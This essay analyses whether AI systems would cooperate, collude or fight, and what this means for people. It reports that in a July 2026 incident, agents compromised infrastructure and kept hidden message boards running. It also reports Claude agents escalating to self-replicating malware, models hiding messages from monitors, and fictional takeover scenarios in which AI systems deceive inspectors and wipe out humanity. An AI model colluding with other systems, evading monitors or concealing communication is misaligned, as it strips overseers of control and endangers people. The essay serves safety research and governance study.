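OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. In a later test, it found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's software and instructions. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an online commentary, argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly ordinary, and complains that the company published almost none of the agents' reasoning.

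In Cotra's personal view, the incident is more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover that starts with the company that built the AI. She expects agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside such a company within another six months.

OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had been improvising message boards since at least May. On July 6 the company replaced the system that held an earlier board, erasing its messages, but agents were communicating again two days later. Anderson also recounts a report by Britain's AI Security Institute that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs. Cotra's forecast goes well beyond this evidence. The July agents were trying to pass a test, seldom tried to hide from people, and showed no sign of a plan for keeping power. Cotra could answer that agents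 could use the same abilities just as well for a more dangerous aim.

### Whether rivals would do the same

The July agents faced few of the obstacles that would keep two rival systems from cooperating. They had no prize to divide and little reason to hide their strength from each other. They usually believed unsigned messages from strangers. This would be reckless among rivals, since one hostile agent could have posted false assignments and vetoes. A digital signature would show who made a promise, but not whether the sender will keep it.

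The agents may also have understood each other unusually well. Wijk and colleagues were surprised by how readily agents made sense of messages that seemed to lack essential context, and suggest that having similar models and tasks helped. Two different models did work together in July, but OpenAI had made both. Systems from different companies might have to explain much more to each other.

Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several Claude agents access to the same codebase and told each to convert it into a different programming language. The agents tried to stop each other and often escalated, in some cases to increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware. Having the same developer therefore did not prevent conflict between agents with opposed goals. The comparison is imperfect, because the models and circumstances differed from those in July, but it suggests that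 the OpenAI agents cooperated largely because they had a common aim.

If A and B were each made up of thousands of agents, the July case would be better evidence about relations within each system than between them. Agents on the same side could probably share discoveries, divide up work and replace agents that stopped. This would help each side carry out a deal, but it would also help each side organize an attack on the other. A and B would still need a way to settle who gets the electricity and to enforce the settlement.

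## Whether an agreement among AI systems would protect humans

Suppose systems A and B settle their dispute over the power station with a treaty that both can verify and neither can break. A nearby city has been using a tenth of the electricity. The treaty could reserve that tenth for the city, or A and B could divide it between themselves. Either version could last for decades, because the treaty's stability depends only on what A and B can do to each other. The city keeps its electricity only if at least one system has the goal of preserving the city's supply, or if A and B would lose more than they gained by taking it.

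### The case that people would be left out

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argued that people could not take part in agreements among superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any person, because people cannot reason reliably about such systems' code. If twenty superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, he thought the obvious equilibrium would be that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He also argued that people could not protect themselves by playing the systems off against each other, because a group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as one.

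The theory of program games supports part of this argument. Programs that read each other's code can cooperate because each one's move depends on what the other will do. A superintelligence might predict a person very well, but the person could not predict the AI, so the person would make the same choice whether the AI was about to cooperate or defect. If the person will cooperate anyway, the AI has a selfish reason to cooperate only if the person can later discover that it defected and punish it.

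However, the systems might not gain much by excluding people. If the twenty systems and humanity each held an equal share of all resources, dividing humanity's share among the systems would make each only 5 percent richer. A system that cared only about its expected share would refuse to take part if it saw more than about a 5 percent chance that the seizure would leave it with nothing, for example by starting a fight among the twenty. A defender of Yudkowsky's view could answer that superintelligences would plan well enough to make that risk tiny, and that they would have a second motive, since people left alone might build a twenty-first system.

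Kokotajlo expects that AI systems could compete furiously, or even fight, and still cut people out of whatever deal they reach, as long as they found it easier to deal with each other than with people. He compares them to the European colonial powers, which were constantly at war with each other yet divided up much of Africa and Asia more or less peacefully. He imagines a Native American prophet who expects the laws that keep the peace among Europeans to protect his people too, if they register as a nation and sign treaties. Kokotajlo writes that the prophet would have been "disastrously wrong". *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* gives a similar example, in which a tribal leader tries to play two industrial nations off against each other. The nations communicate better with each other than with the leader, see through the scheme and conspire against the leader's people.

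These comparisons show that rivals can agree at a weaker party's expense, but some weaker parties have kept their independence. When fourteen powers met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to set rules for claiming African territory, no African state had a seat. Yet Ethiopia stayed independent by defeating an Italian army in 1896, and Siam survived between British and French colonies partly because both empires found it useful as a buffer. Weaker parties did better when they could hurt the stronger ones or were useful to them, but humans might be neither dangerous nor useful to a group of superintelligences.

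### A treaty that people cannot check

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), describes how AI systems could deceive people through a deal with each other. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) sums up the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. In the first, the "race" ending, the leading American and Chinese systems have different goals, neither of which their makers intended. They secretly agree to support each other against people, while each persuades its own country to build new weapons.

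In 2029, the two systems propose to end the resulting arms race by jointly designing a successor, Consensus-1, that would want both countries to flourish and would replace both systems. International monitors watch as the United States installs it on its chips. Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise between the two systems' own goals. It waits until its position is secure, and in 2030 it wipes out humanity.

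The story is not evidence that this will happen, but it shows how a treaty could pass inspection and still be a trap. A value handshake protects the parties that can check it, and the monitors could confirm which program the chips were running but not what its goals were. *AI 2027* also notes that a joint successor could serve people well if they knew how to control its goals, because anyone who could make a superintelligence follow a specification could make it follow a treaty.

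### Why people are poor partners for a binding deal

People could instead try to bargain with the AI systems. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses Fearon's bargaining model to examine whether such talks would succeed. He considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humanity. He finds that three causes of war would be especially strong.

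The first obstacle to a peaceful settlement is disagreement about who would win a war. AI capabilities are hard to measure, a war between people and AI would have no precedent, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same facts. If both were too confident of winning, there might be no agreement that both preferred to fighting.

Shifts in power would make any deal hard to trust. AI systems tend to gain ability as their makers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may learn to improve themselves. As they became more capable, they might no longer want to keep a promise they had made a year earlier. People, like the declining side in the earlier two-period example, would then have a reason to attack early. AI systems that foresaw this would have a reason to hide how fast they were improving.

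Goldstein's third cause is a lack of *focal points*, solutions so obvious that each side expects the other to choose them. Human enemies sometimes limit a war by sparing each other's cities or stopping at a border. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory for people to spare in return. Even if both sides wanted a limited war, they might not find a limit that both would recognize.

This analysis does not cover AI systems that are vastly stronger than people. Goldstein compares that case to people stepping on anthills, where bargaining models do not apply because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. If the AI systems had a 99 percent chance of winning and fighting would lose them 1 percent of the value at stake, they would demand at least 98 percent and leave people at most 2 percent. As their victory became more certain and their losses from fighting fell, people's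 share would shrink to nothing.

AI systems would also have trouble trusting people. People cannot prove their intentions by showing their source code, and a government that signs a treaty may lose the next election to opponents who would abandon it. AI systems that could inspect and bind each other would have little reason to prefer an alliance with people, whom they could not bind in the same way.

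### Law and trade

The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful that shared law would protect humans. He argues that AI systems with different goals would need law to settle their own disputes. If people lived under the same law, a system that robbed them would weaken the rules that protected its own property. Hanson also rejects the exclusion argument's premise that AI is vastly better at coordination, calling it "implausible on its face". The example of the twenty systems supports his case, because a gain of 5 percent would seldom be worth a threat to the whole legal order.

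Law can protect the members of a group and leave out everyone else, as it did among the colonial powers. If all the AI systems understood that only people would lose their property, seizing it need not make any of the systems feel less secure. They might not need human law. Goldstein describes how they could build their own institutions, using online polls to make decisions, digital currencies to pool money, and cyberattacks to punish systems that broke the rules. They might begin with strikes and eventually have taxes and police.

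Hanson's argument is more persuasive if AI systems expect to be overtaken. A system that may be obsolete in a year has reason to want laws that protect the weak, and to worry about setting a precedent for robbing them. This reason would disappear if the systems agreed to stop building stronger successors, or if they merged into one that had no rivals.

Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann hope that voluntary exchange will protect humans. In Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of their book, they describe civilization as a superintelligence that already serves human interests, because it combines the knowledge of many specialists through dealings that increasingly benefit everyone involved. They want AI systems to join it as new participants. They argue that if each system is small compared with the rest of the world, it will need the others and have an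 interest in keeping dealings voluntary. They suggest as a model the US Constitution, which sets institutions against each other instead of relying on any of them to have the right aims.

Their argument that people would still have something to trade relies on *comparative advantage*. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 100 designs or make 50 repairs, while a person can produce one design or make two repairs. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to make one repair, it could produce two designs. If it gives the person one design for each repair instead, it keeps the other design, and the person gets two designs an hour instead of one.

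This makes trade better than no trade, but it does not guarantee that people could live on what they earned, or that the AI would gain more from trade than from theft. If the AI could use the land and electricity that support the person to produce ten designs an hour, it would gain more by taking them. One reader of the book objected that voluntary exchange has been good for people but not for orangutans, which cannot take much part in human society even though they are good at things people are not. The reader also warned that because people make systematic mistakes, a much cleverer partner could offer them trades that they would freely accept but that would leave them worse off.

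Miller and his co-authors reply that animals suffer because nobody set up boundaries between species, but people still have time to set them up with AI. They concede that the arrangement could collapse if one participant grew nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. A tight alliance of AI systems might count as such a participant, so the arrangement would protect people less as the systems got better at binding themselves to each other.

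### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights, including the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI that owns nothing, and whose owner may shut it down at any time, has little to lose by turning against people. If it could keep what it earned, it would profit from a long series of small exchanges and have a reason to preserve the courts that enforced them.

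Suppose an attack on people would be worth 60 to an AI, and peace is worth nothing to it because it has no rights. The AI will then attack. If rights let it earn 10 a year from trade, and a payoff next year is worth 90 percent of the same payoff now, peace is worth 100 and the AI prefers it. But if the AI grows stronger and an attack becomes worth 200, its earnings from trade must more than double for peace to last.

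Property could also help an AI grow stronger, since it could spend its earnings on computing power. Rights therefore give an AI a reason to keep the peace, but they also make it more dangerous if it stops wanting to. Goldstein also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, but systems that could copy themselves might soon outvote everyone else. Legal rights look most useful while AI systems still need people and people can still enforce the law against them. AI systems whose owners can delete them at will all have the same reason to resist, which might unite even rival systems, and legal rights could weaken that shared interest.

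### Whether advanced AI would become benevolent

People would need less protection if AI systems came to value them. Yamakawa hypothesizes that advanced AI may converge on benevolent values, but stresses that this is only one possible scenario. He proposes research on how AI systems could develop ethics by interacting with each other and their surroundings. The systems might discover rules that keep their society stable and discourage destruction, then refine those rules without relying on human values.

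At first, AI systems would depend on people for power, maintenance and new hardware, which would give them a practical reason to keep people safe. Yamakawa expects that dependence to shrink, so AI systems would have to become benevolent before it ended. He also warns that overly tight restrictions during this period could give AI systems a reason to turn against people, while weak ones could let many rogue systems spread.

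Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt that greater intelligence would lead to benevolence. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, so capable systems should come to agree about how the world works. Nothing comparable corrects their goals, because many different goals are equally consistent with the facts.

Even if AI systems developed ethics among themselves, those ethics might not extend to people. A rule against sabotaging each other's data centers could keep two systems at peace without protecting any humans. Human morality is an uncertain guide to whether AI ethics would include people. Many people care about animals that can't bargain or retaliate, but people also raise and kill billions of them every year.

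### Whether diverse systems would collude

The exclusion argument depends on AI systems recognizing a common interest against people and managing to act on it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, disputes that this would happen automatically. Foresight Institute quotes his 1988 suggestion that AI systems can control AI systems. Broadly, he thinks people could use many systems with different training, knowledge and tasks, and have some check the work of others. Collusion would then require cooperation among systems that had little in common, and any of them might expose the rest.

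If each of twenty systems has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting a plot, the chance that at least one reports it is 88 percent. If the systems are copies that all reach the same decision, that chance is only 10 percent. No agent is known to have alerted a human in the July 2026 incident, but nearly all the agents in the attack ran the same model, so the incident is weak evidence against Drexler.

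Yudkowsky replies that if twenty systems much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think people could get them to defect. He accepts that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating. The disagreement is therefore partly about how capable the systems are, and Drexler's approach could be useful for some time even if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligences.

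Keeping AI systems from communicating freely may already be difficult. Miller and his co-authors describe a study by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI gave investment advice. It had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal, but it was allowed to discuss the weather. When asked about Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. This meant little to human readers, but a second AI worked out the warning and changed its investment advice. The study shows that two AI systems can pass a message unnoticed, but not that they would use this ability against people.

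Honest systems would also have to convince people. In *AI 2027*, a weaker model finds signs that a stronger one is sabotaging safety research, but a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the stronger model. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later story from the same group, the AI Futures Project, has two leading systems test each other. One is honest. The other has tampered with its records and casts doubt on its accuser, and the human scientists cannot tell which to believe.

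### One ally among the AI systems

People might be safe even if most AI systems did not care about them. *The Polarity Problem* assumes that each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, and asks whether people would be safer with one surviving superintelligence or with many. A single survivor chosen without regard to its values would have a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's. With twenty independent systems, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one shared them, but on average eighteen would not. The answer depends on whether a small minority could make the others respect its wishes. If it could, even a tenth of the world's resources might be plenty for people.

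In the story by AI Futures Project, two AI systems with goals of their own threaten a war that they would probably lose. The American system, which is loyal to its makers, negotiates with the two systems and agrees to divide outer space. One of them gets half, the other gets a quarter, and the United States and its allies get the remaining quarter and keep Earth. The two systems get more than their strength would justify because the American system, like the people it represents, would rather accept a smaller share than risk mass death. A new version of Consensus-1 enforces the deal.

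In the story, the agreement protects the people who have a faithful AI system to negotiate for them, but not everyone. The Chinese government and other authoritarian governments fall, having learned too late that the AI systems they relied on had betrayed them. They accepted Consensus-1 because they thought the treaty was much narrower than it was, could not check what the AI systems had designed, and had few alternatives to war. The author also tried an ending in which the treaty upheld the interests of many nations, but ran into problems. He does not know whether this reveals something about the world or only a lack of imagination.

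### Faithful systems that push people aside

Faithful systems may still be unsafe together. In his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch tells several stories in which AI causes human extinction, but no single person or machine is responsible. A *robust agent-agnostic process* is one that would continue even if different agents took over the roles in it. Critch's main example is competitive pressure to produce.

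In one story, companies gradually hand over their management to AI systems. The most automated companies act fastest and win the most business, and they increasingly trade with each other. Eventually they form a "production web" that can run without outside input. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are sure something is wrong, the companies are too well defended for anyone to stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

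The alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano objected that this is an ordinary failure of intent alignment. An AI manager that was trying to do what its board wanted would explain what was happening and ask for help in preventing it. If food ran short, it would work to secure food. Christiano accepts that competition would push companies to produce and invest as efficiently as possible, but says this does not determine what they do with the proceeds. An aligned company could grow as fast as the others and still spend its wealth on people. He also thinks that keeping people alive and well would cost very little compared with what such an economy could produce.

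Critch answers that alignment comes in degrees, and that small errors add up. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserved 99.99 percent of what people cared about, only about 37 percent would be left. He agrees that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but worries about the early period, when companies that ignore human values could quickly outgrow the rest. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One doubles every month, while the other stops to consult its board and doubles only nine times every ten months. After two years, the first will be about five times as large as the second.

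Critch's boards foresee this and allow their AI managers to act without consulting them. Each manager does what its board told it to do, although every board would prefer that all the companies slow down. The boards are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and better intent alignment within each company would not by itself remove it.

Kosoy allows that AI systems serving different owners may need to be able to cooperate, but suggests that people could leave the design of cooperative AI to systems that were already aligned. This is plausible if the AI systems managing companies have time to reach an agreement before the fastest companies pull ahead. In Critch's story they do not reach one, and people die as a result. A binding agreement among the AI managers to slow down and keep consulting their boards could have saved those people.

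## What people could do to help AI systems cooperate safely

An agreement among AI systems could save people, as in Critch's story, or kill them, as in *AI 2027*. Anyone who wants to help AI systems cooperate therefore has to make good agreements easier to reach without also making deadly ones easier.

Dafoe and colleagues divide the ability to cooperate into four parts: understanding what others want and will do, communicating with them, making commitments that others believe, and building institutions that support these abilities. Hammond and colleagues divide the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination, as they define it, occurs only between agents with the same goal, while conflict occurs whenever agents with partly different goals miss a Pareto improvement. Two systems that commit to incompatible demands are in conflict by these definitions, although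 Clifton calls that miscoordination. The table shows how building each ability would affect each failure.

| Ability | Ways to build it | Miscoordination | Conflict | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Training with varied partners | Reduces it | Reduces it, unless the systems use what they learn to exploit each other | Makes it easier |
| Communication | Shared vocabularies, fast channels | Largely solves it | Helps if each side can check the other's claims | Makes it easier, unless people can read the messages |
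| Commitment | Enforceable contracts, caution about early promises | Rarely matters | Removes some causes but strengthens threats | Makes secret deals last |
| Institutions | Identities, mediators, liability, shared records | Supply common rules | Enforce deals and settle disputes | Can expose and punish it |

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable systems may also be better at pursuing their own interests at others' expense. People's help is therefore most valuable in preventing conflict and collusion.

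### Training with varied partners

A system can learn to bargain well with its training partners but badly with others. Suppose a developer trains system A to divide 100 units with partners that accept any offer of at least 30. A learns to demand 70. If it later makes the same demand of a rival that refuses anything below 50, both get nothing. If enough of its training partners had held out for 50, A would have learned to demand only 50, which both kinds of partner accept. Demanding 70 earns more on average only if more than five in seven partners would accept 30. Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiating agent trained against too narrow a range of tactics could be catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high.

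Flexibility also helps. Stastny and colleagues found that agents did better when they could switch between norms of fairness. In 2025 Jha and colleagues reported that agents that had practiced with one partner in many different environments could coordinate with partners they had never met. Both players in those tasks wanted the same result, so the finding is relevant to miscoordination but is little evidence of how agents would deal with rivals.

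Other methods are meant to change what agents learn from each other. In *opponent shaping*, an agent chooses its moves partly to influence how the other agent updates its strategy. For example, it might retaliate early to teach its partner that defecting leads to worse outcomes. When Hammond and colleagues reviewed this work in early 2025, researchers had tried it only on fairly simple learning agents, not on agents built from language models.

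Developers could also give a system a dislike of unequal results, which has improved cooperation in simulated dilemmas. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, if training reduces a player's payoff by a fraction g of its lead over the other player, exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 − 5g. Mutual cooperation is still worth 3, so cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator when g is above 0.4. The game then becomes a Stag Hunt, because the player still does better by defecting against a known defector than by letting itself be exploited.

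Training AI systems to cooperate is difficult because each owner decides how to train its own. A company might not want its negotiator to care about a competitor's losses, and one company's choice does not bind the others. Hammond and colleagues point out that a method that requires every agent to use the same learning algorithm is unlikely to work among independent, self-interested developers. A less demanding option is to remove harmful habits that models pick up from human writing, such as vengefulness and the *fixed-pie error*, the mistaken belief that one side can gain only what the other loses.

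### Removing rewards for spite

Training that rewards an agent for beating others can teach it to harm them. Clifton proposes finding and removing such training, as long as this does not make the agents less competitive.

Whether an agent benefits from spite depends heavily on how developers calculate scores. In the earlier example, an agent gains on its only opponent by giving up 1 point to make the opponent lose 3. In a group of ten, where each agent's score is compared with the average of the other nine, the opponent's loss lowers that average by only a third of a point, so the spiteful agent ends up two-thirds of a point worse off. With these numbers, spite helps an agent only in groups of two or three. If the developer rewards each agent only for its own points, spite never helps it.

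This change could make AI systems somewhat less capable. Much of AlphaGo's strength at the board game Go came from playing against itself, and competition pushes agents to find and fix their weaknesses. But competition can also teach agents unwanted skills. In a 2021 experiment cited by Hammond and colleagues, an agent whose interests partly conflicted with the others' learned to manipulate them through a shared communication channel.

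Hammond and colleagues note that nobody had established whether rewarding agents for outperforming others makes them more prone to conflict, or whether any such effect persists after further training. A developer could test both by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one for how far it outscores other agents and the other for its own score alone, and then pairing each with unfamiliar partners.

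### Whether systems trained alone would cooperate

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that such changes are too small if training still treats the rest of the world as fixed, an approach they call "solipsistic". In the usual mathematics of machine learning, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ follows when a system takes action a in situation s. Training treats these probabilities as independent of the system's *policy* π, its overall way of choosing actions. But once the system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it, so the probabilities depend on its policy and are written Pπ(s′ | s, a).

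An AI system that benefits when its partners yield gives them a reason to stop yielding. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three AI reservation services that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants even though each system worked as intended. They also cite research on electricity grids, which found that demand can swing up and down instead of evening out when many automated devices respond to the same price signal at once.

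Trivedi and colleagues argue that even if a system is capable enough to predict how others will adapt, those others may adapt to the prediction as well. The system then has to model their model of its own behavior, and so on. It has to stop at some point, and it is then treating the others as fixed again. The researchers add that even a perfect predictor would lack legitimacy if it imposed its preferred outcome on people who had no say.

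This is a good argument against judging cooperation by tests with fixed opponents, but it gives weaker support to the claim in the paper's title. The paper reports no training experiment, and it defines cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. AI systems could fail at that and still work together. The paper's evidence includes language models that set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and others that divided markets between them.

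The experiments by Tewolde and colleagues also suggest that existing models can capture most of the gains from cooperation if they have contracts or mediators. Some developers already train models together, as OpenAI did before the unsanctioned cooperation of July 2026. That incident is a warning that models trained to cooperate can carry the habit into situations where nobody wanted it.

Trivedi and colleagues also reject the idea that competition alone will produce cooperative systems. Competition rewards cooperation only if others can recognize and punish cheats in time. AI systems often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind shell companies. Cooperation may therefore depend on someone making it possible to recognize and punish cheats.

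### Identities, contracts and courts

In 2025 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed *agent infrastructure*, shared technical systems outside the agents. These would link an agent's actions to a responsible person or company, shape how agents deal with each other, and help detect and undo harm. An agent's identity could include who owns it and who has certified it. A shared log could record whether system A or system B drew extra power first. An "undo" function could stop a mistake from setting off retaliation if the action was reversible, such as a bank payment, but it couldn't reverse the destruction of a turbine.

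Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2025) considered whole economies of AI agents. They suggest an auction in which every agent starts with the same budget. If agent A needed electricity mostly at night and agent B mostly during the day, each could spend its budget on the hours it valued most, and neither would gain an advantage from having a richer owner. They also suggest controlling how easily money and goods pass between the agents' economy and the human one, so that a crash among agents would do less damage outside their economy. These are proposed designs and are not based on results from working economies.

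The best evidence that such institutions could help comes from Tewolde and colleagues, who found that models gained much more from contracts and mediators than from reputation. Giving AI systems identities may therefore do little unless something else rewards good conduct. Software enforced the contracts in these experiments, but real contracts would need courts, and Hammond and colleagues describe the law on AI agents' obligations as underdeveloped.

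Suppose A and B damage the power station in a dispute that neither company that owns them intended or could reasonably have foreseen. A court might find neither company liable. Even if both were liable, it could be hard to say how much of the harm each system caused. Under *joint and several liability*, the station's owner could recover the full amount from either company, which could then seek a contribution from the other. Each company would then have a reason to care whether the other's system was safe to deal with. The drawback is that a careful company might have to pay for a careless one.

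People could help AI systems avoid misunderstandings by giving them a small, fixed vocabulary for offers, warnings and withdrawals. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, so the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line. AI systems would not need faster communication, but they would need words that meant the same thing to each of them. Dafoe and colleagues compare scuba divers' few, precise hand signals with sign languages, which can express almost anything. Divers give up flexibility to avoid dangerous misunderstandings. People could also read this vocabulary, and it would leave less room for hidden messages. Languages that machines develop among themselves can be efficient, but they usually lack familiar features of human language, such as building complex meanings from reusable parts.

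Companies will probably build some of this infrastructure without being asked, such as communication standards, which make agents more useful and so more profitable. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to invest too little in monitoring and incident reports, whose benefits go mostly to others, and suggest that governments may have to support these. All of these institutions work only if people can enforce the rules. A court can fine a company whose AI system breaks a contract, but it may have no power over a system that no longer needs its owner, its bank account or the power grid.

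### Teaching caution about commitments

Training and institutions would do little if a system had already bound itself to a disastrous threat. Clifton suggests an "overseer's manual" on which kinds of reasoning about commitments people should encourage or discourage in AI systems that are trying to do what those people want. It could draw on existing ideas such as random refusal, safe Pareto improvements and switching between norms of fairness. For early systems, it might rule out some kinds of reasoning altogether.

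A useful rule for AI systems would be to plan for incompatible demands before making any. Clifton describes a series of conditional commitments, each of which takes effect only if the previous one fails. If two systems' demands were incompatible, both would move to a second round of bargaining under rules they had chosen earlier, and then to a third if necessary, though even the last round could fail.

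A cautious system can get a worse deal when the other side isn't cautious. In the earlier delegates' game, if A yields and B insists, A gets 40 units and B gets 60. A's caution prevents a clash, but it also rewards B's owner for building a system that insists. If A sometimes refused to yield, at random, that could remove the reward, but some bargains would then fail. Caution is therefore easier to justify to governments, which want to avoid disasters, than to companies competing for each unit.

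People could also limit which commitments AI systems can make. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to ensure that it could retaliate with nuclear weapons even if an attack killed its leaders. Relying less on a human decision made the threat of retaliation more believable, but it would also have made a false alarm harder to correct. Hammond and colleagues recommend deciding in which areas AI systems may bind themselves and keeping people involved when the stakes are high. But a threat may be credible only if nobody can call it off, so a state that wants its threats to be believed has a reason to take people out of the decision.

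### The case for leaving the problem to AI

This work may be unnecessary if intent alignment succeeds. An AI system that is trying to do what its owner wants will usually want to avoid a ruinous fight, because its owner wants to avoid one. If it is also much better than people at research, it can work out how to cooperate with others. Kosoy therefore suggests that aligned systems could design cooperative AI themselves.

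The argument also applies to systems that are uncooperative at first. Suppose A and B can read each other's code, and both would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and get 1 each. A can rebuild itself to cooperate only when it can prove that B will, which lowers A's payoff by 0.1. Before that deduction, A gets 3 if B has made the same change and 1 if it hasn't. If the probability that B has changed is p, A gains 2p − 0.1 on average, so even a small chance, anything above 5 percent, makes rebuilding worthwhile.

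Supporters add that the most important decisions may rest with a few governments and large companies. If AI advisers could honestly tell these decision-makers that a race or war would probably kill everyone, the decision-makers would have every reason to stop it, and there would be few enough of them to negotiate with each other. On this view, the hardest coordination problems come earlier, between the people building the systems, and aligned AI could do the research on cooperation between AI agents later.

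The reply is that waiting might be too late, because an early system may be able to make a binding threat before it can judge whether the threat is wise. Clifton wants early teams of people and aligned AI to start in a "basin of attraction of good bargaining", a position from which further thought tends to correct mistakes instead of building on them. A team that had already locked in a bad commitment, or adopted a method of reasoning that kept leading it to wrong conclusions, might never reach such a position.

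Leaders may also trust a system too much. Suppose a government lets an AI manage a military standoff because it has outperformed people in many other fields. The AI gives honest advice but misjudges the rival. It recommends an automatic threat, the rival's system does the same, and the threats trigger each other before anyone can intervene. Supporters of delegation answer that a system capable enough to be given this authority should be able to predict the danger, which is plausible if its abilities are broad and even. But a government might overlook a weakness in bargaining unless someone had tested for it, and designing those tests is part of the research that supporters of delegation would postpone.

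Aligned systems also inherit their owners' conflicts. Hammond and colleagues accept that AI systems can do less when their owners' aims are flatly opposed, but believe such cases are fairly rare. In most disputes, the owners would gain from a deal and the systems could help them find one.

The case for delegation is therefore strongest for mature, aligned systems with time to think, and weakest for the first systems able to start a serious conflict. People could help most by keeping early choices reversible and developing ways to check whether a system bargains well, leaving a complete theory of fair bargaining for later. If alignment failed, however, tools that helped AI systems cooperate could leave people worse off.

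### How help could backfire

An AI monitor that has learned to get along with other agents may be less willing to report them and may find it easy to talk to them in secret. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one language model hid a message for another in ordinary text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got messages through undetected 26 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 18 percent, and the much weaker GPT-2 never. Success rose significantly when the two models shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked. These models are old, but the trend suggests that a monitor only as capable as the systems it watches may not be enough.

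A different danger is that better commitments can make threats more effective. Suppose A threatens to sabotage B unless B hands over 20 units. If A carried out the sabotage, A would lose 5 units and B would lose either 30 or 100, with equal probability. B knows which loss it would suffer, but A does not. Both know the chance that A would carry out the threat if B refused. B gives in if that chance multiplied by its loss is more than 20.

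| Chance that A carries out the threat | Who gives in | A's average result from threatening | Average damage to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nobody | −0.5, so A makes no threat | 0 |
| 50% | B only if it would lose 100 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| 90% | B in either case | 20 | 0 |

A modest improvement in A's ability to commit, from 10 to 50 percent, makes its threat worth making. The damage occurs when B refuses and A follows through. At 90 percent, there is no damage because B always gives in, but B still loses what A demands. If A could also choose how much to demand, damage could occur even at 90 percent. A would do better by demanding slightly less than 90 units, which B would refuse if its possible loss were only 30.

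The example supports Clifton's warning about partial progress, which applies even if perfect commitment and disclosure would eliminate the losses. Better ways to disclose information could reduce the damage, since A would learn what B would lose and demand only what B would concede, but they would also let A extort B more precisely. Helping B commit to refusing threats would protect B better, as long as A learned of that commitment before making its own.

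### Measuring whether help works

To tell whether efforts to help AI systems cooperate safely are working, researchers would have to measure the effects on people as well as the systems' payoffs. If systems A and B each gain 5 units by taking 10 units that the nearby city uses, a test that adds up only their payoffs will count this as a success. Researchers would also have to test the same system in situations where it should cooperate and where it should refuse, because a higher rate of cooperation alone does not show that the efforts are working.

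Suppose training raises the share of honest deals a system keeps from 70 to 90 percent, but also raises the share of cover-ups it joins from 5 to 25 percent. The training would look successful to anyone who measured only the honest deals. A useful test would therefore ask the system to monitor a partner, let the partner offer it a reward for silence, and measure how often the system reports the offer. It would also measure how many hidden messages the pair could exchange without the monitor or a human noticing.

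For commitment tools, researchers should measure how often systems make threats, how often others give in, and the total damage from threats carried out. They should do this at several levels of commitment power, because the example above looks peaceful at 10 and 90 percent but not at 50. They could also record how soon a system makes an irrevocable demand, what it has learned about the other side by then, and whether it has prepared a fallback.

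The opponents in these tests have to adapt. Trivedi and colleagues call a test *dynamic* if the situations it presents depend on how others respond to the system under test. Against partners that always accept 30 units, a system that demands 70 scores 70 every time. If the partners can learn to refuse, its score may fall to zero. A dynamic test needs opponents that change for strategic reasons, a decision about how far each side models the other, a clear definition of the stable outcome it measures, and results that researchers can compare across systems. Trivedi and colleagues found no existing method that meets all four requirements.

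Hammond and colleagues also suggest including *honeypots*, situations that appear to let a system betray its partner unobserved. Good behavior there would be more reassuring than in an obvious test, though a capable system might recognize the trap.

Testing a system only against copies of itself would miss the most important interactions, which are between rival companies' systems. Companies may be reluctant to lend unreleased models to their competitors, so government AI safety institutes or an industry body could host the tests and let A and B bargain without either company seeing the other's weights. This would cost far more than an ordinary benchmark because each test would require many runs of several advanced models, but it could reveal a dangerous pairing before the two systems bargained over a real power station.
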